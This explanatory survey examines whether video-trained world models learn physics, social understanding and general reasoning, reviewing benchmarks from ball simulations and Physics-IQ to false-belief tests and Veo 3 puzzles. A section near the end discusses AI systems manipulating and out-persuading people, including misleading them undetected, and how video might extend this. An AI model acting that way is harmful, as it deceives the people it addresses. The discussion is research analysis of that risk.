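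Part of the dispute is again about definitions. Spiegel requires an AGI to repair cars, untie knots and prepare food. A system confined to text automatically fails that requirement, and so does one that only watches video. He wants a system that learns by acting, with one perceptual system for images, text and video and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about. He admits that the data for this does not exist on the scale that text does. That shortage is the strongest practical argument for video in his essay, although he doesn't use it as one, because video shows billions of actions that no robot has had to perform, and developers can collect it now.

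## Understanding the physical world

Video may hold plenty of physics that nobody has written down, and a network trained to predict it might still learn only how things usually look. Telling these apart requires a definition of physical understanding that doesn't depend on how convincing a clip is. Researchers test for it in three ways, each stricter than the one before:

1. *Familiar scenes.* The model correctly predicts new examples of the kind of scene it trained on.
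2. *Out-of-distribution scenes.* The model still predicts correctly when the speeds, objects or arrangements fall outside the range of its training data.
3. *Interventions.* Someone changes one thing, such as the strength of a push, and the model correctly predicts what difference that makes.

A network could handle familiar scenes by storing and blending many examples. It would need something closer to a rule to handle scenes unlike those it was trained on, and that rule would have to get the causes right for the network to predict the effects of an intervention.

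A video can look realistic without being physically accurate. A clip is realistic if people can't tell it from camera footage, and physically accurate if it shows what would really have followed from its opening frames. A ball dropped from two metres on Earth lands after 0.64 seconds. If a clip showed it falling under gravity of 7.1 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, it would land after 0.75 seconds, less than three frames later at 24 frames per second. Few viewers would notice the delay, but a robot that relied on the clip's timing to catch a real ball would miss it.

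### Learning the rule or copying the case

With internet footage, it is hard to know exactly what should happen next or what a model has already seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided both problems by training video generators from scratch on simulated balls. Each clip followed a known law: a ball moved at constant speed, two balls bounced off each other without losing energy, or a ball flew sideways while falling. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and computed

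e = average of |v − v̂|

over all balls and frames, where v is the speed in the generated clip and v̂ the true one.

Scaling reduced the error within the training range. For the ball moving at constant speed, a larger network and a hundred times as many clips reduced it from 0.022 to 0.012. That left almost no room for improvement, because the measuring program gave an error of 0.010 even on the real clips. But when the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the same network's error was 0.427, and scaling gave no consistent improvement. A mid-sized network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when its training set grew from 30,000 clips to 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

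Scaling did help with new *combinations* of familiar things. In a second simulator, where objects fell and knocked into one another, each clip contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. A network trained on 6 of these produced physically implausible clips 67% of the time when given combinations it hadn't seen. Training on 60 combinations, with ten times as many clips, reduced this to 10%. For a smaller network trained on the same 60, the rate was 24%.

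To find out what goes wrong outside the training range, the researchers trained a generator on balls moving from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, and tested it on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5. Take a ball moving at 1.5. Nothing pushes it, so over the next two units of time it should travel

2 × 1.5 = 3 units.

The closest speed in the training data is 2.5. A model that simply continued the closest clip it had seen would move the ball

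2 × 2.5 = 5 units,

with a speed error of 1.0, more than eighty times the best error on familiar speeds. This example shows pure copying. The actual generators drifted towards the faster range by varying amounts, according to the study's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*.

The researchers then added mirror images of the training clips, so that balls also moved from right to left at 2.5 to 4.0. With these clips added, some of the slow balls reversed direction immediately after the third frame. No law of motion would produce this, but a network that matched the ball to a similar training clip might, if that clip was a mirrored one. Velocity alone cannot explain the match, because a ball moving right at 1.5 differs by 1.0 from the nearest rightward clip and by 4.0 from the nearest leftward one. The network was presumably also matching on some other feature of the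 picture.

Kang and colleagues also tested which features a video generator relies on most. They trained one on clips in which each colour went with one shape, then gave it a ball in the squares' colour. The ball turned into a square right after the opening frames. In another experiment, all the red balls in the training clips were slow and all the blue ones fast. When the generator was given a slow blue ball, the ball sped up. The researchers inferred from such comparisons that the generator prioritises colour, then size, then speed, then shape. This order is bad for predicting motion, since a ball's colour has no effect on how it moves.

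The generators did somewhat more than copy their training examples. When the training videos left out a narrow range of speeds, the generators still produced correct motion at those speeds. For collisions, they did so even when the gap was wide, provided there were training examples on every side of it. They failed outside the range of the training data. This gives some hope for models trained on internet video, which may cover ordinary life so densely that most everyday scenes fall between training examples, though rare and dangerous events are less likely to be covered.

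### Realism and accuracy in real scenes

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the standard test on real footage. It has 396 videos of 66 small experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. For example, one experiment shows a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle, and another shows a burning match going into a glass of water. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description that does not reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

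The score compares each generated video with the real one on where, when and how much things move, and on how far the pixels differ. Because real events vary a little from one take to the next, the researchers set the scale so that two real takes of the same experiment score 100. The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that takes several frames as input, scored 29.5. OpenAI's original Sora scored lowest, at 10.0.

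Yet Sora's clips looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, a real and a generated clip side by side, it identified Sora's fakes only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It identified those from one version of a model called Lumiere 86.9% of the time. Across the eight models, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy (r = −0.46, p = 0.249), but a sample this small is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Sora's results still show that realism doesn't guarantee physical accuracy.

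Sora also scored low because it often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions not to, and the scoring penalises any change in the picture, even one unrelated to physics. Other mistakes were clearly physical. When the match touched the water, Runway's Gen 3 made a candle appear and lit it. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating. Most pool tables in its training videos were probably green, so this resembles the substitutions in Kang's experiments.

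All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six newer ones, and their design avoids some weaknesses of comparing pixels. It is hard to tell whether a single block is sliding down a ramp at the right speed without knowing the scale of the scene and the frame rate. But if two blocks of different mass start together on identical ramps, they must arrive together, whatever the scale. Principia has 529 such scenes covering eight kinds of motion, all based on real recordings. Each scene has two quantities that should be equal, F₁ and F₂, and for most kinds of motion the score is

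S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block arrives after 1 second and the other after 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. This formula is lenient, so the results are worse than they look. The best average, from the open-weight model Wan2.2-14B, was 0.419. In a scene with that score, one quantity would be nearly four times the other. Scores vary widely, and some clips come close to the law while others fail completely. Google's Gemini Omni, which Genie 4 builds on, averaged 0.409, and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.379. All six models score about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used measure of visual quality.

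Some of the failures in Principia may not concern physics. For projectiles and balls that hit blocks, the researchers checked only whether the right object travelled farther. Guessing would succeed about half the time, but no model exceeded 25% for projectiles or 8% for blocks. In many of these clips, one of the objects probably didn't move as the experiment required, or didn't move at all. Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not automatically separate missing or deformed objects from violations of a physical law.

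### Recognising an impossible event

Generating the right continuation of a video is hard, so a model might have correct expectations that it can't turn into pictures. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with babies, who can't explain what they expect. They show an infant a possible event and an impossible one and measure how long the infant looks at each.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, adapted this method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They used V-JEPA's ordinary prediction error, | ẑ − z |, to measure surprise on pairs of matched clips. In a typical pair, an object passes behind a screen, the screen drops, and in one of the clips the object has vanished. V-JEPA gets a pair right if its error is higher on the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

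V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, with no training on the task. It got a little over 60% right on InfLevel, a set of filmed scenes. It did well on the permanence and shape of objects, and worse on interactions between objects, such as collisions. Models that predict pixels, and multimodal language models asked to judge the clips, scored closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance.

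This result is the best experimental support for LeCun's view that a model should predict representations instead of pixels. It also shows that a model can learn some form of object persistence from ordinary video, without having it built in. But the model only has to rate one of two clips as stranger than the other, and the impossible events all break physical rules outright, not by degree. A network could judge every pair correctly and still be unable to predict how fast a ball falls.

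V-JEPA's expectations also seem fragile. A few months later, Florian Bordes, working with Garrido and others, published a harder test, IntPhys 2. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. Its scenes are more varied and detailed than those of IntPhys. People judged them almost perfectly, while most models performed at or near chance. V-JEPA's expectations may depend on simple layouts. Alternatively, a busy scene may produce prediction errors everywhere, which hide the error caused by one missing object. That would be more a fault of the measure than of the model, but a robot relying on V-JEPA to notice that something is wrong would have the same difficulty.

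Models that can discuss physics in words do not reliably recognise violations either. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four multimodal language models correct footage and simulated violations, and asked whether the clips obeyed the relations in Principia. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66% and the other three scored between 50% and 55%, although all four could presumably have stated the relevant laws.

### Asking for different physics

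*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a problem with most demonstrations. A generated apple may fall because the model understands the scene or merely because the prompt contains the word "falls." One test is to change the physics described in the prompt and measure whether the motion changes by the right amount.

In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three open video generators. They gave each one a first frame and a prompt describing the conditions, such as a scene on the Moon or Jupiter, and calculated the strength of gravity from the object's path in the resulting clip. Their method recovered almost exactly the right values from videos made by an ordinary physics simulator.

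For the generators, the requested gravity made no detectable difference. The seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random noise a diffusion model starts from, mattered more. With one seed, a generator called CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 whatever value between 5 and 15 the researchers requested. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. The average of these two is 9.25, so a test that averaged over seeds would make the model look roughly right about Earth's gravity of 9.8, although neither seed gave the right value. Two of the generators also made bouncing balls rebound with almost no loss of energy, whatever the prompt requested.

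The evidence is thinner than these examples suggest. In ten of the eighteen combinations of model and physical quantity, none of the clips showed motion clear enough to measure. Only five combinations had enough usable clips to estimate the effect of the request, and only one of those estimates was precise enough to show that the effect was practically zero. The object in that case mostly hung in the air. All three generators are also fairly old, and the test scenes showed bare shapes, unlike the video the generators were trained on. A model might also fail because it doesn't connect the word "Moon" with weak gravity, even if it can simulate weak gravity. To check for this in one generator, Khanbayov and Kurban supplied a second frame that implied the right gravity, and the object then hardly fell at all.

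A study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, gets around the language problem by supplying the intervention directly. Its subject is a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The model receives a picture of the lamp, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and a stream of numbers that describe the same movement. It then has to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's swing. The correct answer comes from an equation for a pendulum whose support moves:

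θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ / L) cos θ

Here θ is the lamp's angle, θ′ and θ″ are the angle's rate of change and acceleration, u″ is the ceiling's acceleration, L is the pendulum's effective length, ω sets how fast the pendulum swings naturally, and ζ sets how quickly the swing dies down.

Li and colleagues started with six existing generators, including Wan2.2 and a small version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3. Before further training, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't keep the lamp's shape consistent. The researchers then fine-tuned each generator on 5,206 simulated clips to minimise the usual video-prediction error, with no term that rewarded obeying the equation. After fine-tuning, Wan2.2's average error in horizontal position on unseen cases was 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel.

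To test interventions, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway through a clip, which never happened in the training data. Wan accurately followed 60 of the 63 edits, four other models followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA, followed 27. So a video generator can learn what an intervention does when its training data is suitable. This data is unusually suitable because an earthquake does not depend on what the lamp is doing. It therefore meets Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku's condition about hidden information, which videos of people catching cups do not meet.

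### Knowing the law but not the state

A law describes how a situation changes, so it predicts nothing until one knows the situation. For a ball in the air, with height y, upward speed v and a short time step Δt, the law is

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ Δt

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − g Δt

A photograph of the ball shows y but not v, so even someone who knows the law perfectly would have to guess whether the ball is rising or falling. The position and the speed together are the ball's *state*. To generate a correct video, a model has to get three things right: the law, the state at the start, and the updated state it passes from each stretch of the clip to the next. A low benchmark score usually doesn't show which of these went wrong. In Physics-IQ, for instance, VideoPoet scored 29.5 when it saw several frames and 20.3 when it saw one, probably in part because a single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving.

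Li and colleagues separated the three. They looked first for features of the law that a model could not easily fake. All six generators reproduced resonance, the large swing that builds up when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rhythm. Five of them also kept the lamp on the arc of a circle, as a rigid rod requires. The subtlest feature is that a real pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. Its period is approximately

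T = Tₙ (1 + θ₀² / 16)

where θ₀ is the widest angle in radians and Tₙ the period of a very small swing. Between 10° and 60° the period grows by about 7%. The same five generators reproduced this lengthening to varying degrees, even though it accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips.

But they did so only when the researchers first showed them two seconds of the lamp in motion. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, a generator called HunyuanVideo left it hanging there. After two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it showed the lamp swinging correctly. So the model had learned the law, or something that works like it, but couldn't work out a starting state from a single picture. During training the lamp had always started at rest, and 60° is far from where a lamp normally hangs at rest. Only Wan lengthened the period correctly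 from a single frame, with three of the four seeds.

To test whether the models had only copied the rhythm of the two seconds they had just seen, the researchers replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose period did not depend on its width. The models still lengthened the period almost as much as before.

The third requirement, carrying the state forward, caused most of the remaining error. These generators work in two-second windows, each starting from frames the model has just produced. When Li and colleagues replaced those frames with the true ones, 61–76% of the horizontal error after the first window disappeared. Part of the error comes from delays that add up. If the lamp falls a hundredth of a second further behind in each window, it will be about six hundredths behind after six windows. The total error did grow almost in proportion to the number of windows. Such compounding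 errors probably contribute to the drift that users see in longer Genie sessions, and Zidan and colleagues list them among the persistent problems of world models.

*Apple-π* (2026) also looks for the point of failure, by testing models on three stages of a problem. Its 400 cases cover ten tasks in mechanics, and each begins with a picture labelled with the relevant masses, speeds and angles. The model has to read the quantities and find the objects (perception), choose the right formula and draw the scene at a given moment (formulation), and generate the whole motion (deduction). The highest-scoring video generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1 overall but only 0.315 on generating the motion.

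Some cases combine two laws, as when a ball rolls down a ramp and then flies off the end. The ball's speed at the bottom of the ramp must be its starting speed in flight. Seedance scored 0.389 on these cases, compared with 0.450 to 0.510 on cases with one law. The paper interprets the gap as a weakness in carrying a state from one law to the next, which fits the results on the lamp. But some of the weaker video models did better on combined laws than on gravity alone.

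GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, two image generators that also handle language, scored about 0.70 overall, higher than every video model. Their biggest advantage was in choosing and writing out the correct formula, where they scored above 0.8 and Seedance scored 0.478. This advantage may come from physics learned from text, or just from drawing letters more legibly, since every answer had to be an image. Their scores fell to about 0.41 when they had to show the motion itself as a series of still pictures, so producing the right formula evidently wasn't enough to get the motion right.

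### The comparison with grammar

A common reply is that all these failures are temporary. Language models learned grammar from predicting text, without being taught it, and early models were bad at it. Motamed and colleagues make this comparison and are optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics.

The lamp study is the strongest evidence for this reply. In it, five generators learned how a pendulum's period depends on the width of its swing by minimizing ordinary prediction error, even though the signal in the data was very faint. Language models pick up rare grammatical constructions in much the same way. The study also bears on Kang's result, because Kang's generators had seen only simulated balls, and their failure outside the training range might have been due to that narrow experience.

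Li and colleagues trained two comparison networks on the lamp clips alone, without the broad video training that the six generators had received. These networks were more accurate than Wan on lamps similar to those in training. But for lamps longer or shorter than any in the training data, their swings followed the change in length in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did so in all 36. Given a scene with three lamps, the comparison networks merged them into one. So general video training helped with unfamiliar cases, even though it had not taught any of the six generators to swing a lamp properly.

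The evidence is mixed on whether larger video models do better on tests of physics. In Principia, the larger Wan model scored 0.419 and the smaller one 0.205, although the two may differ in more than size. The larger Cosmos 2.5 model, which is seven times the size of the smaller one, scored 0.199 compared with 0.148, but did worse on three of the eight kinds of motion. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks are not more physically consistent, but their results for Wan don't support such a general conclusion. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng, 2025), which used another benchmark of physical common sense, reports that neither larger models nor better prompts were enough to solve the problem. None of these tests included Genie 4 or Sora 2.

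The comparison with grammar also has limits. A new sentence is mostly a new arrangement of familiar words. It resembles the test with new combinations of objects, where scaling helped Kang's generators a great deal. A ball moving more slowly than any in the training data instead requires the model to extend a quantity beyond the values it knows. Language models have had similar trouble. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that these models do arithmetic partly by recalling similar examples instead of applying the rule.

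The quantities that physics depends on are also often hard to see in video, whereas a model trained on text sees the words that grammar governs. Mass and friction may not be visible at all. In some of Kang's clips, whether a ball fitted through a gap depended on a difference of about one pixel, and the generator produced a plausible clip with the wrong outcome.

Finally, the most important moment in a physical event can be very short. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor during an earthquake. The block should lose some of its speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated clips it lost only 31% as much speed as it should have, although the model had learned the slower rocking between impacts quite well. Unlike a pendulum's motion, which follows the same law on every swing, an impact is over almost at once, so it contributes little to an error averaged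 over a whole clip.

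## Understanding people and social situations

A person's next movement, unlike a falling block's, depends partly on what the person believes, wants and considers acceptable, which a camera cannot record. Social understanding is the ability to predict behaviour from these hidden causes. Psychologists call the part that concerns mental states such as beliefs and desires *theory of mind*.

A model can reproduce typical gestures and expressions without social understanding. Most people smile when they unwrap a present, so a video generator that has learned only this will usually produce a plausible birthday party. The useful tests are cases where the right reaction differs from the typical one. For example, if a woman unwraps a book that an earlier shot showed her buying for herself, a model with social understanding should predict a slight hesitation before the smile. Norms are harder to test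 this way, because knowing what people typically do in a queue, for instance, is a large part of knowing the norm.

### What film shows and what it leaves out

The argument for video is that people communicate a great deal through tone, gaze, timing and signs of status, and seldom write any of it down. A transcript records "yes, of course" in the same way whether the answer came at once or after a two-second pause. If everyone in a meeting glances at one person before answering, the film shows who is in charge, while the minutes probably don't. A model that has to predict what happens next in such footage has some reason to learn these cues. (It needs the soundtrack to learn tone, and V-JEPA trains on pictures alone.)

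The argument against is that film only implies people's reasons and private thoughts, while text often states them. A woman who leaves a party early may be tired, offended or worried about the babysitter. The film shows her putting on her coat, and her diary gives the reason. If m is a mental state and a an action, then

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) · P(m)

If all three states make leaving equally likely, seeing her leave doesn't change their relative probabilities. Later frames may help, for example if they show her phoning the babysitter, but a novel can state m directly. Levine's point that text records thought therefore applies to social situations too.

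The two arguments are compatible, since film may be better for learning cues and text for learning reasons. But training on pictures doesn't guarantee that a model learns the cues. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) compared people and multimodal language models on judging which of several objects a person was looking at. With four objects, people were right 76% of the time, a specialised gaze model 47%, and GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded, 31%. Guessing would give 25%. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, 2026) also found that general models were far worse than specialised ones at locating exactly what someone is looking at, but the gap was much smaller for social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other. More video might help, because people often look at a thing just before they reach for it.

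### A phone moved in its owner's absence

The standard test of whether someone understands beliefs is a false-belief scene, in which a person looks for an object that somebody moved while they were away. Take a 20-second clip:

1. *Seconds 0 to 4.* Ben puts his phone in a drawer and leaves the room.
2. *Seconds 5 to 9.* Mia takes the phone out of the drawer and puts it in a bag.
3. *Seconds 10 to 13.* Mia sits down, and Ben comes back to get his phone.
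4. *Seconds 14 to 20.* Ben turns and starts to search.

A model is given the first three stages of the clip and predicts the fourth. A model that tracks only the phone will predict that Ben goes to the bag, while one that tracks what Ben believes will predict that he goes to the drawer. But so will a model that has only learned that people go back to where they put things, so this clip can't show whether a model is tracking Ben's belief or relying on that habit.

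A second version can, because Ben now stands in the doorway during stage 2 and watches Mia move the phone. He should go to the bag, but the habit model still predicts that he will go to the drawer. A slightly better rule, that people look where they last *saw* a thing, gets both versions right. It fails in a third version, where Ben is out of the room during the move but Mia calls out to tell him where the phone is.

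| What the model tracks | Ben is away | Ben watches | Ben is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the phone is | bag | bag | bag |
| Where Ben put it | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Where Ben last saw it | drawer | bag | drawer |
| Where Ben believes it is | drawer | bag | bag |

One could extend the rule again to cover what Ben has seen *or heard*, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a model of belief.

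The test depends on very few frames. The inputs for the first two versions need to differ only in the part of stage 2 that shows whether Ben can see the bag. In the output, the first frames of stage 4 show the result, when Ben's head and feet turn one way or the other. Later frames provide a further check. In the first version, Ben should find the drawer empty, look puzzled and try somewhere else, and the phone should not reappear in the drawer.

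Ordinary footage does little to teach a model to predict how people act when their beliefs are false. People mostly know where their things are, so if their beliefs are correct in 95 clips out of 100, a model that always predicts they will go straight to the object is wrong in only five. Films and comedies are probably a better source, since their plots often depend on one character not knowing what the audience knows.

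### Tests modelled on infant studies

The first such tests for video dealt with goals rather than beliefs. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. When the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left again, now for the bear, apparently because they had expected it to reach for the ball.

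*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test for machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. The test shows a model eight clips in which one shape goes to the same object each time, then a ninth in which the objects have swapped places. The model passes if its prediction error is higher when the shape goes to the same place as before than when it goes to the same object as before.

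One of the tested models was trained to predict the next frame of a video. It scored 47.6% on these preferences, where guessing would give 50%, and tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer. It scored over 99% on whether a shape would take an efficient path around obstacles, but it also predicted efficient paths for shapes it had just seen take pointless detours. The model had evidently learned how shapes usually move and almost nothing about a particular shape's goal. It had trained only on clips made for the benchmark, so its failure is weak evidence about how a large model trained on internet video would do. *Relative coordinates are crucial for Ulam's "trick to the train of thought"* (2023) describes a later comparison in which infants recognized such goals and the AI models again failed.

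A contemporary benchmark, which Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *AGENT*, adds the effort an agent is willing to make. Its 8,400 animations assume that an agent weighs the reward R of reaching a goal g against the cost C:

U(g) = R(g) − C(g)

Suppose that climbing a low, medium or high wall takes 1, 2 or 3 units of effort. An agent climbs the medium wall to get object A but gives up at the high one, so A is worth between 2 and 3 units of effort to it. It climbs the low wall for object B but not the medium one, so B is worth between 1 and 2. The agent should therefore choose A when no walls are in the way, even though nobody has seen it choose between the two.

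People judged which of two endings was more surprising with 91% accuracy. A neural network scored 90% on the kinds of trial it had trained on, but 65% when the researchers left one kind of trial within a scenario out of its training, and 71% when they left out a whole scenario. In some trials the agent always avoided the harder obstacle, and the network relied on that pattern instead of working out preferences. A program with planning and physics built in scored 96% on familiar trials and 94% on both kinds of unfamiliar ones. Both systems received object positions instead of pixels, so these results concern reasoning about agents, not learning from video.

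### Multimodal models and beliefs

*MMToM-QA* (2024) tests whether a model can infer people's beliefs as well as their goals from video and accompanying text. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) points out that the video and the text each covered the whole activity, which made it difficult to tell what a model could learn from only one of them. *MuMA-ToM* therefore gives part of each event in text and the rest in video, so a model has to combine the two. However, a multimodal language model may still interpret the video using knowledge of people that it learned from text.

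Newer benchmarks cover more of social life. *CoMMET* (2026), which tests moral reasoning and seven kinds of mental state, notes that most existing tests concentrate on beliefs and use only text. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 filmed episodes, and gave full credit only if a model's stated reasons matched cues in the video. The models scored lowest on timing, which apparently means judging when to respond to someone. Timing is one of the things video is supposed to teach, though these models were also trained on much other data.

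### Social behaviour in generated video

Video generators do well when the right behaviour is also the typical one. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang et al., 2025) tested eight generators on 135 short prompts that describe only visible behaviour. In one, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches, and the test is whether the generated boy helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model, judged each clip on five yes-or-no criteria, including prompt-following and visual stability. The top two generators, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, scored 79.6% and 72.4% overall, and the weakest scored 27.6%. The top two both scored 100% on showing concern for someone in distress, but only 62.2% and 48.9% respectively on giving practical help, as in the pen example.

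When Peng and colleagues removed cues such as gaze and facial expression from the prompts, the two leading models did no worse. The researchers attribute this to stronger social reasoning, but a generator that draws the typical response regardless of the cues should also do no worse. The false-belief scene could help decide between these explanations, but the researchers put it among the tasks too long for current generators and left it out of their main results.

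*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests beliefs more directly. Each of its 372 pictures comes with two prompts that describe different mental states and mention no action. In Ben's case, one prompt might describe him as thinking the phone is in the drawer, and the other as knowing it is in the bag. The generator has to show what he does next. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the clips. In a check on 100 of them, it agreed with the majority of human judges 92% of the time on whether the action fitted the mental state.

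Veo 3.1 did best, showing the right action in 59.5% of clips. The figure was 47.2% for Kling and 11.9% for LTX2.3, which came last even though its clips scored 4.3 out of 5 for visual quality. The paper attributes many failures to an "Omniscient Bias", meaning that generators show people acting on what is true instead of what those people believe.

The scores suggest this is only part of the problem. A generator that ignored the mental state and always showed one of the two expected actions would be right about half the time. Ten of the eleven generators did worse than that, so many of their clips must have shown neither action. Veo was also nearly as accurate on beliefs (58.3%) as on desires (61.6%). If its main fault were omniscience, it should have done much worse on beliefs.

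*MindWorldBench* also supplies the mental state in words, so a generator can pass without working out from the film what Ben saw. Video training would have to teach that skill, but very few tests measure it in pure video models. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), a study of surprise in video world models, deals with physical events, and there seems to be no comparable test of V-JEPA on goals or beliefs. The study's main criticism of earlier tests is that they average a model's surprise over large parts of a clip, which would apply to social tests too. In a false-belief test, researchers would need to measure surprise at the moment Ben turns.

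### Whether video would add to manipulation

Deceiving someone takes the ability tested in the phone example, because a liar has to keep track of what the other person has seen and been told. Better social understanding could so make an AI system more manipulative. But text-based systems are already very persuasive, so the question is what video would add.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in written conversations, using four experiments with 6,923 participants. The models moved people's political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person out of a possible £1, while the canvassers raised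 them by 6.6 pence. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

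A video call might remove much of this advantage. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and a human opponent could talk just as fast. A face and a voice might make up for the loss, but there is little evidence of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. *Future You* (2025) let people talk to an AI version of their future selves through an avatar, voice or text, and found no difference in how connected they felt to that self. With only about 90 participants, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

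A system can also mislead people without being trained on video. In the conversations Hackenburg studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Video could still matter where trust depends on who is speaking. Hackenburg's persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and the researchers note that AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A convincing fake video of a friend or manager could exploit that trust, but making one depends more on realism, which generators already achieve well, than on social understanding. Social understanding would matter more if a system could watch its target, detect a doubtful look and change its approach. The gaze results suggest that the multimodal models in those tests would have been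 poor at this, and Hackenburg's experiments did not measure it because they used only text.

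## General intelligence: whether visual prediction extends to abstract problems

General intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, at or above human level. Great skill at one kind of task is poor evidence of it. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be useless at everything else. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted how objects move and how people behave in videos might still be very bad at algebra.

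In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this measure, a system that learns a puzzle from three examples is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if both reach the same score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns against treating progress on single tasks as progress towards general intelligence. The first of the four fallacies she lists in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence".

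Video training could be sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, both or neither. It would be *sufficient* if a model that learned to predict video well enough could also solve abstract problems, without relying on another source such as text. It would be *necessary* if no system could become generally intelligent without it. LeCun's view is closer to the claim that it is necessary, since his design combines the predictor with other parts that set goals and choose actions.

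### Veo 3 as a puzzle solver

The main evidence that training on video could be enough for general intelligence comes from Google DeepMind. Language models learned to translate and write code even though their developers trained them mostly to predict text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's video generator, Veo 3, had learned similarly broad abilities from video.

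For each task, the researchers gave Veo 3 a picture, which became the first frame, and a written instruction. The model generated eight seconds of video, and they checked whether the clip contained a solution. In one task, a red circle had to slide along a maze's white path to a green circle without crossing a black wall. The tests were zero-shot, meaning Veo had no training on the tasks.

The study covers 18,384 videos. The researchers themselves judged 744 of them, 12 for each of 62 qualitative tasks. The other 17,640, from Veo 3 and its predecessor Veo 2, belong to seven quantitative tasks. Four of those concern seeing and editing, such as finding the edges of objects, and three concern reasoning (mazes, symmetry and visual analogies). Performance on the qualitative tasks varied widely, as a sample of the results shows.

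| Task | Successful clips out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Fetch a walnut from an aquarium with a tool | 11 |
| Complete a 4×4 sudoku | 8 |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 7 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
| Work out a rule from example grids, as in ARC-AGI | 1 |

In ten of the eleven successful walnut clips, something passed through the glass. The paper also describes tasks that Veo 3 failed outright. It filled a blackboard with invented text when asked to solve linear equations, highlighted random letters in a word search, and put jigsaw pieces in the wrong way round. It was most reliable on tasks close to ordinary image processing and least reliable on tasks that required it to follow an abstract rule.

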